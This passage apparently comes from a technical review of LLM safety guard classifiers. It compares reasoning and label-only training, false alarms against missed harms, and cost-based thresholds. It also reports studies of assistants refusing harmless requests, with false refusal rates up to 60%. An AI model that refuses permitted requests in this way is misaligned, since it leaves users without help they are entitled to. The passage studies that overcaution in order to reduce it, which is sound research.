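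The gain on custom policies was larger, at 0.033. Nearly all of it came from CoSApien, a benchmark whose policies can allow what a general policy forbids, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal case. F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882 on CoSApien but only from 0.871 to 0.876 on DynaGuardrail, where the rules overlap more with the training policy. A guard that had only memorised labels would probably raise false alarms on permitted slurs. Reasoning may have helped by reducing these false alarms, but the F1 scores don't show whether it did.

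Sreedhar and colleagues also trained the guard on reasoning for 1,080 conversations in which it has to tell whether a user has strayed from the subjects an assistant is allowed to discuss. This raised the average on custom policies further, from 0.871 to 0.893.

Sreedhar and colleagues found that a reasoning guard trained on 5,000 examples matched one trained on the full set. They conclude that reasoning guards need far less data than other guards, but they report no label-only guard trained on 5,000 examples, which might have done just as well. Their guard trained on 500 examples scored 0.828, but that took 50 passes through the data. In a separate experiment with the same number of passes for every sample size, guards trained on four random samples of 500 averaged 0.746, and those trained on four samples of 5,000 averaged 0.840.

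**Turning reasoning off.** The guard trained in both modes learned to reason on a random half of the examples and to give only the labels on the other half. A marker at the start of the input selects the mode. With reasoning off, this guard scored 0.847 on the standard tests, above both the label-only guard and the guard that always reasoned. The benefit on familiar policies seems to come from training on the reasoning, and writing it out during use added nothing. This fits the results for ThinkGuard and Safety-J, whose labels improved even though they wrote the critique after the label. Turning reasoning on still helped with custom policies.

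Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, gave less favourable results. Reasoning raised the average on standard tests from 0.807 to 0.830, but the guard trained in both modes scored only 0.816 with reasoning off. On custom policies, reasoning made almost no difference (0.834 against 0.831). It improved detection of prompt injection, text meant to override an assistant's instructions, but lowered F1 for a ban on tax advice from 0.874 to 0.745. Reasoning may lead a small model to misapply a simple rule.

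Sreedhar and colleagues trained the guard again with extra copies of the difficult items, those with two or three correct verdicts in four attempts. This raised the score by about 0.005, to the 0.848 in the table.

Reinforcement learning on hard examples worked less well. The best version, which started from the guard trained on 5,000 examples, gained one point on one set of answers but lost one to two points on every other task, and its average F1 fell by 1.1 points. Sreedhar and colleagues noticed that guards trained this way generally had lower recall, meaning they missed more harms. The researchers tried penalising false alarms and missed harms differently in the reward, but no version did better than the guard it started from.

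In RSafe, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised F1 on all six tests. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. RSafe began as a general model with no guard training, while Nvidia's guard had already learned from a much larger teacher. A team that already has good reasoning data should probably focus on harder examples before trying reinforcement learning.

### ARBITER argues both sides

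Each of the guards above follows a single line of reasoning, which can settle on the wrong interpretation early. ARBITER, from Islam and colleagues, writes a case for "safe" and a case for "unsafe", compares them and chooses between them. It then gives the label and, for unsafe requests, the words that justify it. To keep the text short, ARBITER limits each case to 24 tokens and the comparison to 40.

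To stop the reasoning from outweighing the label in training, Islam and colleagues average the loss separately within each part of the output, then add the averages:

> loss = label + marked words + 0.5 × winner + 0.2 × agreement + 0.1 × reasoning + 0.1 × formatting

The agreement term pulls the comparison towards the correct case. The exact weights matter little. Setting every weight to 1 gave an F1 of 88.1 on a validation set, compared with 87.9 for the weights above. Most of the benefit probably comes from averaging each part separately.

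The ablation study supports this. Islam and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested each guard on all three, which gives nine comparisons with a guard that didn't reason:

- With an ordinary loss, arguing both sides lowered F1 in eight of the nine, by 4.9 points on average.
- With the new loss, it raised F1 in eight of the nine, by 1.5 points on average.

Reasoning first can therefore make a guard worse if training gives the label too little weight. But the guard that didn't reason was trained only with the ordinary loss. It also had to write marked words and formatting, so the new loss might have improved its labels too. Without a test of the new loss on that guard, the 1.5 points can't be credited to the reasoning.

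ARBITER is the only paper in this group that reports both error rates, shown here as percentages. Each row shows a guard trained on a different dataset.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0: false alarms | Aegis 2.0: missed harms | WildGuardMix: false alarms | WildGuardMix: missed harms | ToxicChat: false alarms | ToxicChat: missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 22.1 |
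| WildGuardMix | 38.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 13.7 | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| ToxicChat | 12.6 | 26.1 | 6.7 | 36.3 | 2.3 | 9.7 |

The training data strongly affects the balance between false alarms and missed harms. On Aegis 2.0, the guard trained on WildGuardMix raised about three times as many false alarms as the one trained on ToxicChat, and missed less than a third as many harms. All three guards write out the arguments on both sides, so doing this doesn't produce a fixed level of caution. The WildGuardMix guard flagged only 5.2% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, yet 44% of the prompts it flagged there were benign.

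Islam and colleagues also tested ARBITER on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. It missed 3.9% of harmful prompts and flagged 7.6% of benign ones. AprielGuard, another recent guard, flagged 31% of benign prompts at about the same recall. ARBITER's training data probably included similar disguises, although Islam and colleagues call the test unfamiliar. WildJailbreak comes from the WildTeaming project, whose method also produced many of the disguised prompts in WildGuardMix.

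They give no error rates for the guard that didn't reason, so it is still unclear whether arguing both sides reduces false alarms, missed harms or both, although the method was designed to prevent both.

### Guards that read the policy at run time

When an operator's rules change, a guard that can apply any written policy needs only the new text, whereas a guard with a fixed policy needs new labels and new training. Llama Guard has accepted a policy in its input since 2023, and RSafe and Nvidia's guards also use one, but their developers trained them mainly on fixed lists of harms.

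OpenAI fine-tuned its general gpt-oss models into two open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that reason about how a policy applies to a text before they classify it. The developer supplies the policy with each text. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* traces the models to an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding consistent judgements. OpenAI can update its rules in production faster with this tool than by retraining a classifier, and it often launches new models under strict policies that it adjusts later.

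The main published result comes from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report released with the models. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model was 46.3% accurate on an internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The test probably requires a correct verdict under every policy at once, which would help explain why these figures are low for a choice between "safe" and "unsafe". A guard that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

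This accuracy figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed harms. The report's safety scores don't help either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, a summary page, says these scores describe the models as chat assistants, which is not their intended use.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subjects too nuanced for small classifiers, for risks with too few labelled examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than these models on complex risks. TechInformed notes that gpt-oss-safeguard's computing needs and delay can make it impractical to run on all traffic.

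An operator with a new policy and few labels could start with one of these models and have people check its verdicts, including those on some of the texts it passes. The operator could then train a smaller guard on the corrected labels.

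## Testing whether the critiques made the difference

Comparing published guards can't isolate the effect of critiques, because the guards usually also differ in base model, training data and scoring. For example, Na's table lists average F1 scores of 81.96 for WildGuard and 82.05 for the smallest GuardReasoner. WildGuard is built on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, while this GuardReasoner is built on a Llama model with about 1 billion and was trained on three more datasets. Na calculated the GuardReasoner score but copied the WildGuard score from the GuardReasoner paper. Na also labels WildGuard a reasoning guard, although the sample output that Wen and colleagues print for it contains only three yes-or-no answers.

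A same-base comparison trains one base model twice on the same examples and changes only what the model learns to write. Everything else has to stay fixed:

- the starting weights;
- the training texts, their labels and the number of passes through them;
- the training algorithm and the set of weights it may change;
- the prompt, including any policy;
- the test sets and the scoring rule.

Identical settings can still favour one version. A learning rate that suits a one-word target may not suit a hundred words of reasoning, so it is fairer to tune each version separately with the same budget. Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the seed affects things like the order of the examples and can change the score as much as critiques might.

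### Na's test on one base model

Na trained a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters in two ways on GuardReasoner's public training data, which contains both labels and reasoning. One version learned to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. Na repeated the test on T5-base, an older and smaller model, and ran every version with three seeds. A third model, ModernBERT-large, learned only the labels. It is an encoder, which reads the whole input at once and outputs a score for each label instead of writing text. Na calls the trained encoder LeanGuard.

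| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not tested | 82.90 |

On the Llama base, reasoning made no measurable difference. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the effect of reasoning runs from about −1.0 to +0.8 points at its widest. A benefit of two points is therefore unlikely, but a benefit of half a point could easily go undetected with only three seeds.

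The released GuardReasoner of the same size scored 82.05, 0.63 points above the label-only Llama. GuardReasoner also had a second stage of preference training, so the gain may not come from reasoning. Na's encoder gained about as much (0.47 points) from a longer training schedule without reasoning.

T5 scored seven points lower with reasoning. Na suspects exposure bias, which arises because the model is given the teacher's correct reasoning during training but has to rely on its own in use. A small model makes more mistakes in a long text, and each mistake can lead to others. Na treats this result only as supporting evidence, which seems right, since few developers would build a guard on T5-base today.

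LeanGuard's score shows that a small guard can do well without critiques, but not that critiques are useless, because ModernBERT differs from Llama in design and has newer pretraining. A ModernBERT guard trained with critiques might have done even better.

A third of each average in the table comes from detecting refusals, so the scores don't purely measure how well the guards detect harm.

### Whether the reasoning changes the verdict

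Na also tested whether the reasoning affects the verdict. Having the guard write its reasoning several times for each input and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the verdict is effectively fixed before the guard starts to write, and that the reasoning only justifies it.

The low rate of change fits this conclusion, but it would also fit a guard that depends on its reasoning and reasons in much the same way each time. A more direct test would force the guard to answer at once and compare that verdict with the one it gives after reasoning. Changes to five percent of verdicts could also matter. If they all went from wrong to right, accuracy would rise by five points, more than either ThinkGuard or Nvidia's guards gained on average. Na doesn't report how many of the changes were corrections.

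Na's other evidence is from a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. The probe gave a probability of harm of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and just before the verdict, which suggests that the guard leans towards its verdict from the start. But if that figure is an average over many inputs, it could hide rises on some and falls on others that cancel out.

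### Recall at a strict limit and noisy labels

Na's largest difference appeared at a strict limit of 1% false positives, where LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. This is the study's only result at a fixed false positive rate, but the two guards have different base models. LeanGuard is an encoder and the reasoning guard is a Llama model, so the gap could come from the kind of model, the reasoning or both. Na had already trained the label-only Llama, and its recall at the same limit would have helped to separate these effects.

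For the label-noise test, Na flipped a random share of the training labels and trained label-only guards on the result.

| Share of labels flipped | LeanGuard F1 | T5-base F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost almost twice as much. The LeanGuard column comes from a single seed, so it starts slightly above the three-seed average of 82.90. A label-only encoder can evidently tolerate many random mistakes. Na argues that reasoning guards would have no advantage here, because their reasoning tends to justify a wrong initial judgment. That may be true, but Na did not train a reasoning guard on the noisy labels.

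Real labelling mistakes are also less random than these flips. Mistakes that are all in one direction, such as the harmless prompts that Aegis 2.0 probably labels "unsafe", could raise false alarms much more than random flips do. A proper test would need to flip the labels first and then have the teacher write critiques for the flipped labels.

### Setting the results side by side

The table compares Na's results with those of Wen and colleagues and of Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia. It gives changes in average F1 in points, where a point is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

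| Study | Base model and size | Format | Control | Change in F1 | Training seeds | Each error reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (ThinkGuard) | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | label, then critique | labels and categories | +2.5 | not stated | no |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | reasoning, then label | labels | +0.9 | not stated | no |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4 billion | reasoning, then label | labels | +2.3 | not stated | no |
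| Na | Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion | reasoning, then labels | labels | −0.1 | 3 | no |
| Na | T5-base, 220 million | reasoning, then labels | labels | −7.1 | 3 | no |

None of these comparisons reports false alarms and missed harms separately, so we can't tell whether critiques make a guard more careful, more permissive or simply more accurate.

The gains come from the comparisons without repeated training, so they could be due to chance. Sreedhar and colleagues averaged four outputs for each test item, which measures how much one guard's answers vary but not how much retraining would change the guard. Another of their experiments gives a rough estimate of the effect of retraining. They trained guards on four random samples of 5,000 examples, and the average F1 had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If guards trained on the full data vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard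 deviation of about 0.7 points. A gain of 0.9 points could then easily be due to chance, and it doesn't really conflict with Na's result. Gemma's gain of 2.3 points is harder to attribute to chance.

ThinkGuard gives its label before its critique, while Na's guards reason first. The order probably matters, because ThinkGuard's critique-first version scored below the label-only control on BeaverTails. Na didn't test putting critiques after the label, which might have produced a gain like ThinkGuard's on the same Llama base. But order can't fully explain the difference in results, because both of Nvidia's guards reason first and still gained.

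**Model size.** T5 may be too small to write useful reasoning. Among the larger models, the effect doesn't rise steadily with size, since the 4-billion-parameter model gained more than the 8-billion-parameter one. *RealGuard* (2026) tests latent reasoning, in which the model performs extra internal steps without writing them out, at about 1 billion parameters. This method beat label-only training by 1.19 points and further training on written reasoning by 0.65, so written reasoning was about half a point better than labels alone. Na's experiment doesn't rule out a difference of this size. However, *RealGuard* calls the written version "continued rationale training", which suggests that all the models, including the label-only one, had already learned from written reasoning before the comparison began.

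Na says the finding also holds at 3 billion parameters, but the study has no label-only control for the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. Na compares it with the encoder instead, so the models again differ in type as well as in reasoning.

**Unfamiliar test data** is the most promising explanation. The next table shows the average change in F1, in points, when critiques or reasoning are added, separating test sets from the same collection as the training data from other test sets.

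| Guard | Familiar test sets | Unfamiliar test sets |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkGuard | −1.4 (1 set) | +4.1 (3 sets) |
| Nvidia, Llama 3.1 | +0.6 (2 sets) | +1.0 (7 sets) |
| Nvidia, Gemma 3 | +0.5 (2 sets) | +2.8 (7 sets) |

All three guards gained more from reasoning on unfamiliar data, although the difference is small for Llama. Na's test had less room for this benefit, because six of its 13 test sets come from the same collections as the training data. Larger test sets count for more in each task's average, so ToxicChat and WildGuardTest make up about 70% of the score for prompts. If reasoning helped only on unfamiliar data, the average would hide much of the benefit.

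The pattern isn't entirely consistent. On OpenAI Moderation, reasoning added 6.9 points to the score of Nvidia's Llama guard and 10.1 to that of its Gemma guard, but critiques slightly lowered ThinkGuard's score. Na could test the idea by publishing the scores of both Llama versions on each test set, which would require no new training.

The amount of training data may matter too. ThinkGuard had up to 15,000 examples and gained 2.5 points, Nvidia's Llama guard had about 87,000 and gained 0.9, and Na's had about 127,000 and gained nothing. A critique adds information to each example, and a guard with enough labels might learn the same things without it. But Gemma gained 2.3 points from the same examples as Llama, which doesn't fit the pattern, and the studies differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a guess.

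### Evidence from assistants

There is better evidence on both kinds of error for assistants than for guards. *Refuse without Refusal* tests which part of a refusal teaches an assistant to refuse harmless requests. A typical refusal in safety training has two parts:

- a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that";
- a rationale, which explains what is harmful about the request.

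The researchers took 256 harmful requests with refusals and made three versions of each refusal: the statement alone, the rationale alone, and the statement followed by the rationale. They added 1,024 ordinary instructions to each version and trained four base models on the resulting datasets. They measured false refusals on XSTest and OKTest, a similar set of harmless requests, and tested the models on harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. All figures in the table are percentages.

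| Base model | False refusals: statement | False refusals: both parts | False refusals: rationale | MaliciousInstruct prompts answered: statement | MaliciousInstruct prompts answered: both parts | MaliciousInstruct prompts answered: rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 60 | 35 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 48 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 | 52 | 32 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
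| Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 53 | 29 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

False refusals averaged 30% with training on the rationale alone, compared with 53% with training on both parts. But harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 4.5% on MaliciousInstruct and from 1.5% to 2.3% on AdvBench.

Part of this rise may come from the judge, a Llama model that decided whether each answer complied. An answer that explains the danger without declining is harder to classify than one that starts with an apology. When GPT-5.1 judged the same tests, the average compliance rate on MaliciousInstruct was 1% for assistants trained on rationales and 0.5% for those trained on both parts. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick the assistant into complying, the assistants trained on rationales gave slightly fewer harmful answers on average than those trained on both parts.

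The difference in how many harmful prompts the assistants answered also depends on the amount of safety data. With 512 safety examples, assistants trained on rationales answered between 4% and 12% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts, compared with 1% to 6% for those trained on both parts. With 2,048 examples, the difference was only about one percentage point for Llama, Mistral and Gemma. A developer who copies the method should therefore retest the assistant on harmful requests whenever the training set changes.

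A rationale cut to its first sentence worked about as well as the full one, so length doesn't explain why the rationales worked. The fixed opening words seem to have caused many of the false refusals. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, false refusals by the Llama assistant rose from 35% to 55%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing.

Another experiment added a refusal statement only to training examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the Llama assistant's compliance on harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance on these questions stayed at 88% or higher when the word was "drug", "kill", "money" or "steal". The assistant had apparently learned to connect "shoot" with the standard refusal, the same kind of shortcut that critiques should prevent in guards.

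Assistants also refused fewer harmless requests when rationales were specific. They refused an average of 23% when the rationale named the requested action, compared with 34% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". However, specific rationales raised the rate of harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct from 3% to 6%. These results support critiques that address the details of a request, but also suggest that such critiques can make a model more permissive.

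A guard can't leave out its label the way an assistant can leave out its apology, so the closest match to ThinkGuard's format is a refusal statement followed by a rationale, and the closest match to label-only training is the statement alone. Average false refusals for these two were 53% and 51%, so the rationale made little difference. If guards behaved the same way, adding a critique after the label would do little to reduce false alarms.

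The comparison is loose, however, because the assistants saw rationales only for harmful requests. A guard can also learn from critiques that explain why a request that looks harmful is safe, and those are the critiques most likely to prevent false alarms.

### The missing experiment

Critiques can help a guard in two ways. Learning from them may improve its weights, and writing out its reasoning in use may improve each verdict. Most comparisons change both at once. To separate them, an experiment needs four conditions on one base model, which come from combining two choices: critiques in training or not, and reasoning in use or not. (Reasoning written by a teacher counts as a critique here.)

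Nvidia's guard models that can turn reasoning on or off already fill three of the four. The table shows their average F1 on standard safety tests, with the Llama score first and the Gemma score second.

| Training | Label at once | Reasoning before the label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 / 0.807 | not tested |
| Labels and critiques | 0.847 / 0.816 | 0.846 / 0.830 |

Training with critiques accounts for all of Llama's gain, but only 0.9 points of Gemma's 2.3-point gain. The guards trained with critiques also beat the label-only control when giving the label at once, despite having half as many training examples of that kind. These results are encouraging for operators who want fast verdicts, but they don't include variation across training seeds or separate error rates.

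*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a guard, CoLaGuard, that falls between the two columns. It learns from written reasoning early in training and later compresses that reasoning into internal steps, so in use it writes no explanation but still does extra computation. It is therefore a useful fifth condition, but it can't replace a guard that gives its label immediately.

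The empty cell is the hardest to fill, because a guard trained only to output a label may be unable to reason when asked. RSafe offers a way around this, since it learned to reason from rewards for correct verdicts and never saw a teacher's critique. Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning in other ways, so this cell would be less well controlled than the rest. With it, we could calculate whether reasoning in use helps more after training with critiques:

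> interaction = (critiques, reasoning − critiques, label at once) − (labels only, reasoning − labels only, label at once)

A positive result would mean that the guard needs good examples of reasoning before its own reasoning becomes useful, while a result near zero would mean that the two benefits are additive.

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points between seeds, as in Na's study, each condition needs about four seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, and about 11 seeds for the same chance of detecting a half-point difference. The experiment should report the false positive rate and recall on familiar data, unfamiliar data and custom policies. It should also compare recall after setting every guard to the same false positive rate.

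Another useful control would be critiques with their words in random order. If guard models handled these as well as the models that Wadhwa and colleagues tested on commonsense questions did, developers could stop paying for well-argued critiques.

None of this would take much compute. Each fine-tuning run took Sreedhar and colleagues one to four hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, and reinforcement learning took four to eight hours on one or two such machines. One guard whose reasoning can be turned on or off fills both cells in the row for critiques, so four seeds of the basic experiment would take 12 training runs and fewer than 100 machine-hours.

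## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed harms

The best threshold for a guard's score depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common harmful requests are. The threshold can also change which kind of guard looks better. A guard that reasons before giving its label may be more accurate at the default threshold than one that labels directly, but catch far fewer harms once the operator limits false alarms.

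### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed harm. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it is a mistake only if the text is benign. Passing the text has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when:

> p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP
>
> p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

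If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the operator should flag a text even if it has a 95% chance of being benign.

The harm from a false alarm or a miss depends on what happens after the classifier's verdict. Redirecting a request to an older model, as Anthropic does with some cybersecurity requests, probably inconveniences the user less than blocking it. A miss also does no damage if the assistant refuses the request on its own. If the assistant refuses four-fifths of the harmful requests that reach it, a miss is on average as bad as 4 false alarms instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 0.2.

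The rule works only if the guard's score is calibrated, which means that about 5% of the texts with a score of 0.05 really are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the guards of the time were poorly calibrated. One of the corrections it tested is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of the score by a constant T:

> log-odds = log [p / (1 − p)]
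>
> corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

Temperature scaling with T set to 2 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.91. The developer chooses T on labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of traffic. Scaling keeps texts ranked in the same order, so it only changes the threshold the operator should use and can't improve the recall available at a given false positive rate.

The mix of inputs matters too. About half of the examples in the main training sets are harmful, so a guard may be calibrated for a mix very different from real traffic. The correction multiplies the odds:

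> odds in traffic = odds on the labelled set × (harmful-to-benign ratio in traffic / harmful-to-benign ratio in the labelled set)

Suppose that half of the labelled texts are harmful but only one request in 200 is. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a real probability of 0.5%, and the threshold of 0.048 corresponds to a score of about 0.91. An operator who applied 0.048 directly to the score would flag far too many requests. This correction assumes that the harmful and benign texts in the labelled set each resemble their counterparts in traffic.

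An operator with a good labelled sample of traffic can skip calibration. It can count the false alarms and missed harms at each possible threshold, weight the counts to match the traffic, multiply each by how serious that kind of error is, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

### Recall at a strict limit, with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues tested how reasoning affects the trade-off between false alarms and missed harms. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three passes over GuardReasoner's data and ran it in two modes. In the first, the model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then measured the probability that its next word would be "Unsafe". In the second, they placed the opening of the answer directly after the request, so that the model skipped the reasoning, and measured the same probability.

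Recall at 1% false positives was 13.8% in the first mode, as mentioned earlier, and 40.0% in the second. The table gives the results for each test set as percentages, with a default threshold of 0.5.

| Test set | False positive rate, reasoning, default | Recall, reasoning, default | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.7 | 88.4 | 27.3 | 63.0 |
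| WildGuardTest, prompts | 7.9 | 88.3 | 23.7 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest, answers | 9.3 | 55.0 | 6.1 | 21.2 |
| Aegis | 11.0 | 86.6 | 22.4 | 53.4 |
| BeaverTails, answers | 14.3 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 30.7 |
| XSTest, answers | 17.9 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 78.2 |
| SafeRLHF, answers | 23.8 | 52.7 | 1.9 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 24.8 | 95.2 | 19.0 | 42.1 |
| HarmBench, answers | 44.1 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Weighted average | 15.3 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |

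Reasoning lowered recall at the 1% limit on all nine test sets. The researchers also tested eight models with no guard training, three of them built to reason, and reasoning lowered average recall at this limit for every one, by 2 to 24 points. Na found a similar gap between LeanGuard and a reasoning guard, though the two had different base models. XSTest and HarmBench are small sets, so a few benign texts with very high scores are enough to produce the zeros in recall there.

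The two modes seem to use the same weights, though Chegini and colleagues never say so outright. The paper's appendix describes a single training run in which every example included reasoning, and it mentions no label-only guard. The 40.0% therefore measures a guard that learned from written reasoning but skipped it in use, so it is not evidence for label-only training.

The result suggests that learning from reasoning may help a guard that answers without reasoning first. At the 1% limit, the training raised the share of harmful texts the same Llama model caught without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0%, but lowered the share it caught with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8%. The researchers didn't try training on the labels alone, which might have improved detection without reasoning just as much.

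Accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 gives the opposite ranking, with 80.6% for the guard that reasons and 76.9% for the same guard without reasoning. Much of this difference probably comes from where the default threshold falls. At that threshold on ToxicChat, the guard was right on 86.7% of prompts without reasoning and 92.6% with it. At the threshold that allows 1% false positives, the guard without reasoning would be right on about 94% of the same prompts, so its scores were good but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them.

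Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning does better when an operator can accept more false alarms. This fits their results for hallucination detection, in which a model checks whether an answer is supported by its source documents, but not their safety results. At false-alarm limits of 3%, 5% and 15%, reasoning did not raise the average recall of the five ordinary models without guard training; at best, it tied. The trained guard, tested at limits up to 5%, caught 46.0% of harmful texts with reasoning and 62.6% without.

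### How reasoning makes wrong verdicts look certain

To see where the high scores come from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning after each word and asked for a label. One benign prompt in the paper is "Hey, I have a query". The model wrote that the prompt was too vague to judge, then that it could be a legitimate question or "a potentially harmful request". The probability of "unsafe" rose from close to zero at the start to 99% at the end, although the reasoning had added no information about the user.

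Once a model has written that a request may be harmful, it gives the label "unsafe" a high probability even if the reasoning is poor. That probability then mostly measures how well the label fits the reasoning, rather than how likely the request is to be harmful.

This matters most when the limit on false alarms is strict. Suppose a test has 1,000 benign texts and the operator allows ten false alarms. The threshold has to be above the eleventh-highest score among the benign texts. If that score is 0.60, the guard can still flag every harmful text that scores higher. But if reasoning has pushed it to 0.998, the guard misses even harmful texts that score 0.99. With reasoning, the trained guard's scores clustered below 0.1 and above 0.9, and wrong verdicts were among the most confident. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, including many of the errors.

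The paper also shows that the probability of "unsafe" rises during reasoning, on average, across all the benign texts that the reasoning guard flagged. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the average includes only texts with final scores above 0.5, so an average that started below 0.5 had to rise. It leaves out texts on which reasoning lowered the score and prevented a false alarm.

For two models without guard training, the paper counts how verdicts changed when the model reasoned, on 8,474 benign and 5,548 harmful texts. The totals below follow from those counts.

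| Model | False alarms, no reasoning | False alarms, reasoning | Missed harms, no reasoning | Missed harms, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,095 | 453 | 1,694 | 2,647 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,762 | 954 | 1,115 | 1,569 |

At the default threshold, reasoning made both models more permissive, removing about half of the false alarms and adding several hundred missed harms. Llama's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.9% because the added missed harms outnumbered the false alarms removed, although Chegini and colleagues present its figures as an illustration of how reasoning increases accuracy. Qwen's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.0%.

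These counts are some of the clearest evidence on how reasoning while the guard is in use changes each type of error, since only the mode differs. They also help explain the poor recall at 1%. Reasoning resolves many doubtful cases, but the remaining false alarms score so high that the operator can't remove them without also missing most of the real harms. A guard trained on critiques might shift the balance differently, but the paper gives no matching counts for one.

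### What the rates would mean for a million requests

The table applies the trained guard's average rates to a hypothetical million requests, of which 5,000 are harmful. The last two columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses, reasoning | Misses, no reasoning | Total cost, reasoning | Total cost, no reasoning |
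|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false positives | 995 | 4,815 | 4,010 | 97,000 | 81,000 |
| 1% false positives | 9,950 | 4,310 | 3,000 | 96,000 | 70,000 |
| 3% false positives | 29,850 | 3,390 | 2,260 | 98,000 | 75,000 |
| 5% false positives | 49,750 | 2,700 | 1,870 | 104,000 | 87,000 |
| Default, with reasoning (15.3%) | about 152,000 | 1,155 | not reported | 175,000 | not reported |

With no guard, all 5,000 harmful requests would get through, for a total penalty of 100,000. The reasoning guard at its default threshold would do worse than this, and only about one in 40 of its flags would be correct. The option with the lowest penalty in the table is the guard run without reasoning at a threshold that allows 1% false positives, though it would still miss three in five harmful requests.

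The ranking depends on how heavily a miss is weighted against a false alarm. If one miss counted as much as 200 false alarms, the default threshold would have the lowest total in the table, about 383,000, compared with 610,000 for the guard without reasoning at 1% false positives. The default has the lowest total of these options when a miss counts as more than about 143 false alarms. This supports using a low threshold but provides little evidence about reasoning, because there is no result for the same guard without reasoning at 15.3% false positives.

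Choosing a limit on false alarms also implicitly sets how many false alarms the operator will accept to prevent one miss. When the guard doesn't use reasoning, raising the limit from 0.1% to 1% prevents 1,010 misses but adds 8,955 false alarms, or about 9 for each miss prevented. Raising it from 1% to 3% adds about 27 for each miss prevented. An operator who chooses 1% from these options is acting as if one miss were as bad as 9 to 27 false alarms. That may be reasonable for insults, but it is much too low for help with a biological weapon. A guard that scores each kind of harm separately would let the operator set a lower threshold for the worst kinds.

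All of these rates are averages over benchmarks, which mix prompts with answers. The benchmarks also contain many benign texts chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. The rates on the real requests in ToxicChat would give about 67,000 false alarms and 580 misses at the default threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard would miss 3,635 harmful requests with reasoning and 1,850 without. Chegini and colleagues also fitted their thresholds to the test data, so an operator who sets a threshold on one sample should expect a somewhat different rate on the next.

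### Attempts to recover the lost recall

The simplest remedy is to run the guard both with and without reasoning and average the two scores. For hallucination detection, averaging worked better than either mode alone. With QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without it and 58.0% with averaging. Averaging was also slightly more accurate than reasoning alone.

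Chegini and colleagues tried averaging on safety too, with five models that had no guard training. These are the mean results over the five, as percentages:

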